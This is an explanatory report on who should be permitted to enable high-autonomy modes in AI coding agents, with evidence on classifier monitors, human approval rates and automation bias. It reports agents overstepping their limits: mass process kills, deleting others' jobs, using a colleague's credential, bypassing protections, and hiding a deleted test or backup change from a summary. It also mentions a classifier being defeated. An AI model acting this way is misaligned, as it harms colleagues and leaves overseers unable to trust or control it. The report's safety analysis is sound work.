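# Who Should Be Permitted to Turn On High-Autonomy AI Modes

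## What high-autonomy modes are and who controls them now

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or send messages, as well as write text. Agents usually come with a setting that determines how much they may do before a person has to agree. The most cautious setting makes the agent wait for approval at each step, while the most autonomous lets it work alone for hours. Any organisation that uses agents has to decide, if only by leaving the setting unchanged, who may let them work with high autonomy and whether that permission should depend on a qualification, seniority or someone else's approval.

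Suppose a software engineer wants to leave an agent running overnight on the company's systems to do a routine job: update some old code, run the tests, fix what breaks, and have the result ready for review in the morning. Companies already work this way. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and gets finished code changes back for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But the agent will have the same access as the engineer's account, including to some things that belong to other people, and nobody will be watching it. Does the engineer need anyone's permission?

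### One command in three modes

The model in an AI agent acts on a computer only by writing requests, such as terminal commands, which ordinary software carries out. The software returns the output, and the model reads it and writes the next request, repeating this loop until the task ends. A permission prompt pauses the loop before the software carries out a request, so that a person can see the command and approve or reject it.

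Suppose that at two in the morning the agent requests a force push. Programmers keep shared code in Git, a system that records every change, and a force push replaces the history on the shared server with the version on the engineer's machine. This is sometimes the right thing to do after tidying up the history, but it can also erase a colleague's work. What happens next depends on the agent's mode. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has all the modes that matter here.

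Under per-action approval, which Anthropic calls Manual mode, the software stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's current documentation. An agent left running overnight in this mode would stop at its first file edit, long before the force push, and so would achieve very little. Users can write rules that approve certain commands in advance, and by June 2026 about half of those who use Claude Code in a terminal had done so. Some of these rules are broad enough to approve almost any command, so a session in Manual mode may have less human review than the name suggests.

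In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions instead of the engineer. Explicit rules apply first, and the agent can mostly read files and edit inside the project folder without review. The classifier reviews the rest, mainly shell commands and network requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier worked in two steps at launch: a fast filter answered only yes or no and tended to block, and a slower pass reasoned about whatever the filter had flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read, so neither a plausible excuse nor planted text can reach the classifier directly.

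Auto mode blocks force pushes by default. The engineer can clear the block in advance, but only with a message that names the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, in this case the branch. A general "you can force-push" is not enough. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and looks for another route, perhaps an ordinary push to a new branch, which auto mode allows. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person, so the overnight run has to wait until morning.

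Anthropic tested the launch version of the classifier on 52 overreaching actions from real sessions, and it let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as consent. For instance, it accepted a request to clean up a proposed change as permission for a force push. The sample was small and Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the percentage is a poor guide to its current error rate. The kind of error seems more informative, because it depends on how precisely the person wrote the request.

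In bypass mode, the force push runs without review by a person or a classifier. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, which rules out the company's live systems. Rules that forbid a command outright still apply. The software also prompts the user before running a command that it recognises as deleting their home directory, and blocks the command if nobody answers within two minutes, but the user can turn this prompt off. If the company has protected the branch, the shared server may still reject the push, regardless of the agent's mode.

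Auto mode and bypass mode are both high-autonomy modes because they let consequential actions run without a person approving each one, but their levels of risk are very different.

### Gates and gatekeepers

A gate is any condition an engineer must meet before turning on a high-autonomy mode. One is a qualification, meaning competence demonstrated through training, a test or supervised practice. Another is seniority, meaning job grade or years served. People often use seniority as a stand-in for competence because it is much easier to check, but how well it predicts competence is an empirical question. A third is sign-off, which requires a colleague or the organisation to approve use of the mode for one task, a project or a fixed period, and sets no requirement for the engineer's own abilities.

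An organisation can combine these controls. It might let qualified engineers run agents overnight on test systems, but also require sign-off when the work touches live ones. Each control has its own weakness. Even a well-qualified engineer can point an agent at the wrong database when tired, and a manager can sign a request without understanding it.

The AI developer builds the high-autonomy modes, decides which customers can see them and sets the default mode for new sessions. The organisation using the agent sets rules for its own staff, within the limits of the developer's settings. A state could make a condition for using these modes law, as states do when they license pilots. A developer can study millions of sessions but doesn't know whether a particular engineer is careful or which server holds the payroll. The employer can find out both. A legislature knows neither, but only it can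 bind companies that don't want a rule.

### Who decides today

For the most part, the developer sets the default, and the individual user then decides whether to turn on a high-autonomy mode. Anthropic's listed requirements for auto mode in Claude Code are a suitable model and provider, and an organisation that has not turned the mode off. Every plan qualifies, and none of the requirements concerns the individual user. A user in Manual mode can switch to auto mode by pressing Shift+Tab, with no confirmation step, or by choosing an option on a permission prompt that approves the command and changes the mode at once.

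Bypass mode takes slightly more effort to turn on. The user has to enable it when starting the session and, the first time only, accept a warning that they are responsible for what follows. The only approval needed is from the user who wants the mode. Even so, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026.

Organisations can override all this, and administrators can lock or remove either mode. Since 23 October, according to Anthropic's changelog for the product, owners of Enterprise accounts can also grant or withhold cloud sessions based on a member's role. This is closer to a rule about people, but it controls where the agent runs, not which permission mode it runs in.

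Anthropic's position changed considerably during 2026. It released auto mode as a research preview for the Team plan on 24 March, the date given on *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, an administrator had to approve the mode before use. Anthropic described a slightly looser arrangement. In the desktop app, the mode was off until someone enabled it in the organisation's settings. In the terminal, developers could start it with a flag, though administrators could disable it.

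Anthropic then removed the conditions one by one. It dropped the flag in April. In May the mode reached Pro, a plan for individuals (Anthropic, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026), and in June customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud could opt in. General availability followed on 10 July. These steps let more people choose auto mode. On 14 August it became the default permission setting in Claude Code, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*, so it now applied to people who had made no choice. The change covered the individual plans and the Team plan. Users who had already picked a different default kept it, though some got a one-time question about switching, and a default set by a Team administrator stayed in force.

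Anthropic justified the change mainly on safety grounds. Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, which suggested that many had stopped reading them. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than the testers did.

In August, auto mode remained opt-in for Enterprise customers so that administrators could review the change, and Anthropic promised to notify them before changing the default. As of December 2026, their situation varies by product. In Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor have started in auto mode since the 28 September release. This applies to every provider and every plan, including Enterprise, unless someone has configured another mode, and the current documentation still describes this default. For organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, sessions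 start in Manual mode, but users can still switch to auto mode with Shift+Tab.

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, is more conservative. Anthropic's *Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* describes two switches for its "Automatically approve" mode. One makes the mode available to members and is on by default. The other starts new tasks in that mode and is on for Pro, Max and Team plans but off for Enterprise. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default for them. Since Claude Code had already switched in September, the promised email seems to concern the other apps.

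Anthropic has also reversed one expansion of auto mode. On 29 September it began starting some scripted runs, which have no person present to answer a prompt, in auto mode. On 16 October it returned them to the stricter setting, which blocks any action that needs approval unless a rule allows it. An overnight job that the engineer launches from a script may therefore start with less freedom than one left open in a terminal window.

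OpenAI offers much the same choice in Codex, its coding agent, but with a different default. Until April 2026, users could choose either frequent approvals or Full Access, which removes them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presented a third option, Auto-review, in which a separate agent reviews requests in the user's place. OpenAI says approval requests still go to the user by default. According to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page, Auto-review and Full Access appear in the desktop app's menu only after the user enables them in the settings, and modes that an organisation forbids are shown as disabled.

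Even in its cautious setting, however, Codex edits files and runs routine commands without asking for approval, as long as it stays inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* specifies that by default the sandbox allows no network access and no writing outside the active workspace. Codex asks for approval when it needs to go beyond those limits. A force push needs the network, so it would wait for the engineer in the default mode, go to the reviewing agent under Auto-review, and run without approval under Full Access.

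OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, has a similar series of permission levels, which its *Permission modes* lists as "ask", "auto" and "full". In OpenClaw's "auto" mode, when the reviewer cannot safely approve a command, the decision goes straight to a person, whereas Claude Code's "auto" first has the agent look for another approach. This difference matters at night, when that person may be asleep.

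High-autonomy modes have converged across products but their defaults have not, so an employer's starting point depends on which agent its staff use. An engineer who wants Codex to work overnight has to turn on a high-autonomy mode. A company that wants only trained people to use it can keep the default and help those people turn it on. With Claude Code, the same company has to take the mode away from people who have had it since the summer or autumn and may have arranged their work around it. Some will object, and they can be expected to quote Anthropic's report that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the mode from differences in the kind of engineer who chooses to use it.

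A company that removes auto mode but leaves bypass mode available could end up with agents running under fewer checks than before. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were making its engineers more likely to skip permission checks altogether.

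## Deciding which modes need a gate

A gate can stop people who would have done no harm, so it makes little sense to put one on every mode that skips approvals. Whether the overnight run needs a gate depends on what the agent could do with the engineer's account before morning and on what the engineer would do if refused.

### What could go wrong before morning

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, separates the factors that make an agent's mistake more severe from those that make it more likely. Sensitive data, write access and irreversible actions raise the severity. Autonomy raises the likelihood, as do complicated tasks and exposure to outside systems. Changing the mode therefore changes the chance of a bad action but not the damage it can do, which depends on the agent's account and the systems that account can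 reach. So the same mode may need a gate on one server and not on another.

Reversibility probably matters most. If the agent breaks a source file overnight, the engineer can restore the earlier version from Git in the morning, but nobody can take back an email that gave a customer the wrong price. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build, defend and test, ranks reversibility above every other property of an action because it "converts an error into a cost". Reversibility also doesn't depend on who gave permission. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a property of the action itself, which depends on the tool and how hard it is to roll back in practice. A tested backup might restore a deleted database, whoever approved the agent's access. Sometimes the easiest way to make a mode safer is to fix the system without changing who may use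 the mode.

Some harm cannot be undone, though. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a setup in which the agent sees a summary of its changes after each command and can reverse them. Of 682 tasks, 21.2% ended in harm, no better than the 19.7% they found with no approval step. They attribute this to leaked credentials, which an agent cannot recall once it has sent them.

How far the damage can spread depends mostly on what the agent can access. In one internal incident that Anthropic describes, an agent in a long session tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units that run programs on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. An agent with access to only a single test machine could not have attempted anything on that scale, whoever was supervising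 it.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detection and rollback cannot be enough for the worst cases. If a harm is irreversible and larger than the institution is willing to bear, either the agent must not have permission to take the action, or the action must go through a separate path with its own authorisation. That seems right for the payroll database. The company should withhold the database password from the agent before assessing which engineers are careful.

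The main reason to gate a mode, rather than let each user decide whether to turn it on, is that it could harm third parties. Engineers have less reason to be careful when a mistake would destroy a colleague's work instead of their own, because their own task still gets finished. Anthropic gives the example of a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

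This can happen without an attacker. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had a second model steer each one into a planted situation. In one of these situations, the agent's own credential failed while a colleague's valid credential sat in a nearby file. The three models tested used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of every 100 trials. The temptation was planted in every trial, so the rate across ordinary sessions must be lower. The situation affected the results more than the choice of model did, which suggests checking what the agent could find on the machine before comparing models. Written prohibitions helped, but not reliably. When the project's instructions forbade bypassing a file protection, two of the models stopped doing so entirely, but the third, Kimi K3, continued.

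The classifier's reliability also matters in auto mode. Besides missing 17% of real overreaching actions at launch, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, according to Anthropic. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions, but they warn against treating it as a guarantee. Synthetic cases may well be easier than real ones.

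Independent evidence is less favorable. When Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on their 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when no approval was required. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, and the no-approval runs used different agent software, so this tests auto mode's design more than the product people use. The result still points to a weakness in how the classifier judges a command from its text, since the harm may come from code that the command triggers. Their own system first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and judges the effects, which reduced harmful outcomes to 6.7%.

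Dayos, a business-automation company whose case IMDA describes, scored each type of internal IT request before letting an agent handle it. The scores covered how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets. The requesting user confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but a qualified engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes production deployments and security changes.

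The sorting looks sensible, except that Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible. Revoking access does not make someone forget what they have already read. The engineer's qualification matters only for the middle group, because the easy requests don't need it and Dayos did not consider it enough for the dangerous ones.

### Scales of autonomy

A company might try to use a ready-made scale instead of sorting the modes itself. The best known is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by the role left to the user. The paper illustrates each level with the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

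| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and direction |
| 4 | Approver | The agent returns only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for something consequential |
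| 5 | Observer | The user can read a log and press an emergency stop |

Auto mode fits the approver level fairly well. Bypass mode comes close to the observer level, except that the user can still interrupt and redirect the agent. Manual mode is hard to place because the user approves constantly while the agent does most of the planning. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, rates Claude Code from level 1 to level 4 depending on the mode, so a rule that assigns one level to the whole product would misclassify some of its modes.

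Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is and from what they call agency, which depends on the tools the agent can use. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and very little agency, and hardly anyone would want a gate on it. The scale is meant to describe how much a person is involved, not how much damage an agent can do, so a company that put its gate at level 4 regardless of access would restrict plenty of harmless work.

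They propose using the scale to issue autonomy certificates, digital documents that set the highest level at which an agent may operate. To get one, a developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, with an "autonomy case" containing evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Each certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, so changing any of them could invalidate it and require a renewal.

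These certificates are for agents, not the people using them. They could help a company decide which products to buy, but the company would still have to decide whether a particular engineer may use a particular mode on a given occasion. They also suit coding agents rather badly. Feng and colleagues give a new tool for manipulating databases as an example of a change that could void a certificate, and engineers routinely connect tools like that to their agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated their reliability, without considering the user's competence.

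*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, July 2026) moves the decision from the developer to the organisation. It gives each system two ratings, one for what the system can technically do and one for what the organisation allows it to do. Reviewers consider the possible impact, whether the actions are reversible and who would be accountable, then choose an allowed level no higher than the system's capability rating. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the system goes back for redesign.

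The allowed levels are nicknamed "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". With "eyes on", the agent acts under supervision, and its actions must be approved, reversible or mitigated in some other way. With "mind on", people set the goals and limits beforehand but do not approve individual steps. The overnight run belongs in this category. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at "eyes on" or below.

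Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil deliberately runs one level of autonomy below what they can handle. One could find and repair gaps in drilling data by itself, but a person approves the consequential repairs because a badly run job can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers work through about 20,000 oil-field reports a year and only gives advice, because equipment of the wrong size can't be corrected once it is down the well. Zheng and colleagues publish no incident rates for either system, so it is hard to know whether these limits prevented any incidents.

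The separation is still useful because it gives a company a reason to refuse auto mode on a particular system without arguing that the agent is incompetent. But the permission level is set per system, so everyone who uses that system gets the same one. Giving people different levels makes sense only if some supervise agents better than others, which experiments on expertise would need to test.

### What refused people do instead

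So far, the comparison has been between using a mode and not using it. But people who face a gate have other options, and some are worse than what the gate prevents.

Aviation has a well-documented case. Children under two may fly in the US on an adult's lap, and safety campaigners have long wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require a separate child seat. The FAA agrees that an infant is safer in one, but has refused to require it because some parents would drive rather than buy another ticket, and driving is far more dangerous. The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) estimated that the average family's fare would rise by 45% and that about 14% of the affected families would switch to the road. Over ten years they would drive 6.4 billion extra miles. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, the rule would cause 72 additional deaths and save perhaps one infant.

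The 14% is the weak point, because the FAA assumed it from general travel patterns rather than observing it, though the agency argued that its conclusion would hold even if its estimates were five times too high. In AIN's *Where is the FAA's "Diversion" Theory*, a former crash investigator complains that the agency came up with the diversion argument instead of issuing a rule. The University of Washington's *Proposal to require child restraint seats in airlines could cause more deaths* (2003) describes a more cautious calculation. Researchers there asked what share of parents would have to drive before the rule did net harm, and got 5–10%. A break-even figure is useful because people who disagree about how many parents would drive can still agree on what would settle the matter.

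A gate on auto mode could backfire in a similar way. Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users, frustrated by approvals, switched to Full Access, which removes the checks. Others wrote rules so broad that almost any command got through, or approved commands they did not fully understand. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python". The post doesn't give the share of people who took each route, so there is no equivalent of the FAA's 14%, estimated or measured. A company could find its own figure by introducing the gate on one team and comparing session logs from before and after.

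The engineer with the overnight job has an accepted alternative, which is to work in Manual mode during the day and approve each command. Whether the gate improves safety then depends on how well people decide which commands to approve.

### People against the classifier

Anthropic tested this in the study behind its August 2026 decision to change the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Researchers call this a seeded error, a fault planted to see whether a supervisor notices. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

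The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and let through only 6 that the testers caught.

These figures also show that the testers would have added little to the classifier. The classifier caught 937 commands and the testers caught 6 more, for a total of 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to every approval raised detection by about half a percentage point, and 110 commands still got past both.

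The overlap is more discouraging than the total, because the testers did worse than usual on the 116 commands the classifier missed. At their usual rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16 of these, but they stopped 6. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so an ordinary reviewer may be a poor backup. A very good reviewer who could catch half of the 116 would raise the combined figure to about 94.5%.

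Testers also became less attentive during a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But people do not seem to approve everything an agent shows them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, but the gap suggests that they give more thought to a few substantial decisions than to a hundred small ones.

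A working engineer's detection rate may well differ from 13.6%. Anthropic, which develops auto mode, ran the study and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose and could not know which database mattered or which branch belonged to a colleague. An engineer who knows these things might catch much more. But the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, both of which should have made them more alert than usual. The biggest gap in the evidence on who should hold permission is that Anthropic published no results by expertise. Requiring a qualification would look very attractive if the most experienced tenth of the testers caught 60% of the commands, but pointless if they caught 15%.

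The study also compared people with the classifier on a fixed set of commands, but attackers adapt. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that an outside security researcher defeated the classifier later in August.

To support the experiment, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. A model graded these sessions again, once for the severity of any harm and once for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

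This comparison fits the experiment's result, but it is weaker evidence and couldn't have established that result alone. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how often it flags sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm across all sessions in the sampled accounts could be the same in both modes. Those accounts had all agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis, so the sample may leave out more cautious companies. Users also chose their own mode at the time, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing.

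Anthropic's engineers called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves each action by hand, and the August announcement still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

### Working out what a gate is worth

All of this fits into a simple formula, applied to the sessions that a gate stops:

**net value = harm avoided − benefit lost − harm from the substitute**

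The harm avoided is the harm those sessions would have caused in the restricted mode. The benefit lost is the useful work that the substitute would not deliver. All harm counts, including harm to colleagues and customers, which the engineer might leave out of a private calculation. People who pass the gate carry on as before, so they affect neither amount unless qualifying makes them better supervisors.

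Suppose a gate stops 1,000 sessions. Assume that agents would attempt one dangerous action per 100 sessions, or ten in total, and that each one that gets through costs $10,000. A company should replace these two assumptions with its own figures. In Anthropic's study, the classifier let through 11% of dangerous commands, and a person approving each action let through 86.4%.

The first case is a gate on auto mode at a company that leaves bypass mode available. We assume that 600 of the 1,000 sessions move to Manual mode, 150 move to bypass mode, and 250 don't happen, and that the company loses $20 of useful work for each session that doesn't happen. Without the gate, 1.1 of the ten dangerous actions would get through in auto mode. With the gate, about 5.2 get through in Manual mode and 1.5 in bypass mode.

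If the company gates bypass mode on its ordinary systems but leaves auto mode available, 800 sessions might move to auto mode, 150 to Manual mode and 50 to an unapproved tool without any checks. The loss of useful work is smaller, say $5 per session, because auto mode rarely interrupts. About 2.7 dangerous actions would then get through, compared with all ten in bypass mode.

| Per 1,000 refused sessions | Gate on auto mode | Gate on bypass mode |
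|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | $11,000 | $100,000 |
| Benefit lost | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Harm from the substitute | $67,000 | $27,000 |
| **Net value** | **−$76,000** | **+$68,000** |

The dollar amounts mean little because most of the inputs are guesses. The difference in sign is more robust because it depends on what people use instead of the gated mode. Most people switch to something safer when bypass mode is gated, but to something more dangerous when auto mode is gated.

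The auto mode result has a break-even point like the one for child seats. If the classifier lets through 11% of dangerous actions and bypass mode lets through all of them, restricting auto mode increases total harm once more than 11% of the refused sessions move to bypass mode, even if the rest become perfectly safe. Because that threshold is low, a company that wants to restrict auto mode should lock bypass mode first.

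However, the break-even point depends heavily on how well the classifier works. It rises to 17% with the 17% miss rate from launch, and would be about 75% in the benchmark that Wu and colleagues used, where auto mode removed only about a quarter of the harm. At 75%, the gate on auto mode would lose about $12,000 instead of $76,000, which is close enough to zero that slightly different guesses could make the gate worthwhile.

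Whether bypass mode needs a gate depends on where the agent runs. In a disposable container with no network access and nothing valuable inside, a dangerous action might cost $100 to clean up. The gate would then prevent at most $1,000 of harm and lose $5,000 of useful work. Willison goes further than Anthropic's advice on bypass mode and recommends a container or similar sandbox for any agent that runs unattended. A sensible rule would leave bypass mode open inside such an environment and restrict it everywhere else.

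A gate on auto mode can also be worthwhile, but only under demanding conditions. Suppose the engineer's overnight job involves the payroll system, where a dangerous action costs $100,000, and the other assumptions stay the same. The company has locked bypass mode, so anyone denied auto mode goes back to approving each command by hand. Per 1,000 sessions, the gate now avoids $110,000 of harm and loses $20,000 of useful work, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from manual review stays below $90,000. That would require reviewers to catch more than 91% of the dangerous commands. The gate would save a net $40,000 if they caught 95%, but lose $774,000 if they did only as well as Anthropic's testers.

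## Whether trained and experienced people supervise automation better

A company could lock bypass mode and let only qualified engineers leave an agent running on its live systems. That rule helps only if qualified engineers prevent or catch more of the agent's mistakes than unqualified ones. Experiments with doctors and software developers partly support that assumption, but the advantage is smaller than one might hope and depends on the kind of expertise the qualification tests.

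At least three kinds of expertise matter, and a person may have some without the others. Subject expertise is knowledge of a field, such as programming or radiology. Tool expertise is knowledge of the automated system, including the mistakes it tends to make. System knowledge is familiarity with what the automation is changing, such as a codebase or database, and with who owns each part of it. Under a seniority rule, an engineer with twenty years' experience who joined last week would get the permission ahead of a junior colleague who has spent a year running the company's agent on the same code. The engineer has the subject expertise, but may never have used the agent and won't know which server holds the payroll. The junior colleague knows both the agent and the servers, but much less about programming.

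### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output when it is wrong, or to miss problems the system doesn't flag. If an agent reports that all the tests pass, and the engineer accepts the change without noticing that the agent deleted the one test it couldn't fix, the engineer has made an error of commission by acting on bad output. If the agent also changed the backup schedule but left this out of its summary, an engineer who reads only the summary makes an error of omission. Complacency means checking an automated system too little, usually because it has worked so far and other tasks need attention. An engineer who runs four agents at once while answering messages is likely to become complacent.

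*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. Complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for people's attention. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey traced both problems largely to how people divide their attention. This would explain why expertise is an incomplete defence, since someone who can recognise a dangerous command can still miss it when attending to something else.

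A more recent mammography experiment tracked where radiologists looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers they caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. In those cases they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so at least part of the problem arose before they made any judgement about the image.

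None of this settles whether companies should require expertise to turn on high-autonomy modes. Experts can be vulnerable to automation bias and still be much less vulnerable than novices, and a company needs to know how large that difference is before deciding.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurement. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

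| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a big difference only when the tool's suggestion was wrong. In those cases, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. When the suggestion was right, the groups differed by less than three percentage points. A manager who watched them work with a reliable tool could hardly have told the good supervisors from the poor ones. The same is probably true of engineers supervising agents, so a test of supervision has to include cases where the agent gets something wrong.

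Most of the benefit of experience also appeared only in the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to Inside Precision Medicine. When given wrong suggestions, these radiologists did about 21 points better than the moderately experienced group, which did only five points better than the inexperienced group. If engineers are similar, requiring three or four years' service would exclude many people and improve supervision very little. But the study had only 27 radiologists across the three groups, so exactly how performance changes with experience is uncertain.

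Inexperienced readers were particularly easy to mislead when the suggested rating was too high. In those cases they averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the most experienced. A rating that is too high leads to unnecessary follow-up, whereas one that is too low can leave a cancer untreated. For an engineer, too, the more worrying error is when the agent makes a situation look safer than it is.

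*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, presents the comparison as strong because the same readers saw both right and wrong suggestions. It also warns against applying the figures directly to hospitals, since the radiologists were responding to a made-up product. The error rate is another reason for caution, because suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later images and few hospitals would keep a tool that inaccurate.

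Experience prevents fewer mistakes when errors are rarer. If 300 suggestions in 1,000 are wrong, a very experienced radiologist at these rates overrules about 77 more of them than an inexperienced one. If ten are wrong, the difference is two or three. People may also catch a smaller share of the errors, because they have less reason to check a system that has been consistently right. Dratsch told Inside Precision Medicine that automation bias could become a concern in mammography because screening is so repetitive and standardised. Permission prompts are also repetitive and standardised.

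Reading mammograms differs from reviewing shell commands, but these rates give some idea of how much expertise might change the calculation for the payroll system, where manual approval was worthwhile only if reviewers caught more than 91% of dangerous commands. Reviewers who did as well as the inexperienced radiologists would leave the company $712,000 worse off per 1,000 sessions than auto mode's classifier would, and reviewers who did as well as the very experienced ones would leave it $455,000 worse off. Choosing experienced reviewers would therefore save about $257,000, which is not enough to make manual approval worthwhile.

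### Who gains from AI and who does best with it

A larger experiment, on chest X-rays, seems at first to contradict the idea that experience matters. It involved 140 radiologists, 324 patient cases and 15 conditions. The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition from 0 to 100, sometimes with the AI's predictions and sometimes without, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the reference answer.

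The effect of the AI varied a lot between radiologists. It reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3, when typical errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools before did not predict who would benefit, and combining all three worked no better. Even a direct measure of skill, each radiologist's error without AI, poorly predicted how much the AI would help them.

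However, the same experiment found that radiologists who made fewer errors without AI usually made fewer errors with it too. This finding is more relevant to deciding who may supervise an agent than who gains most from AI, because a company wants the supervisor whose final decisions are best, even if the agent hasn't improved that person's judgement. It is also a reason to prefer a test of skill over a count of years of experience.

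Radiologists also gained more when the AI's predictions were more accurate, so a company may improve safety more by choosing a better agent than by restricting who runs it.

The researchers also found that when they used the same cases to measure both skill and benefit, the weakest radiologists appeared to gain the most, but the pattern disappeared when they used separate cases. Some of the people who had done badly had been unlucky, and their luck evened out the next time. A company could easily be misled in the same way. If it tests its engineers, sends the lowest scorers on a course and tests them again, their scores will probably rise even if the course was useless. To find out whether the course helped, the company needs to compare them with low scorers who didn't take it.

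### Whether training in AI protects people

Much of the training that companies offer teaches people about AI tools rather than about their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course of this kind. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

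The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians then graded the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

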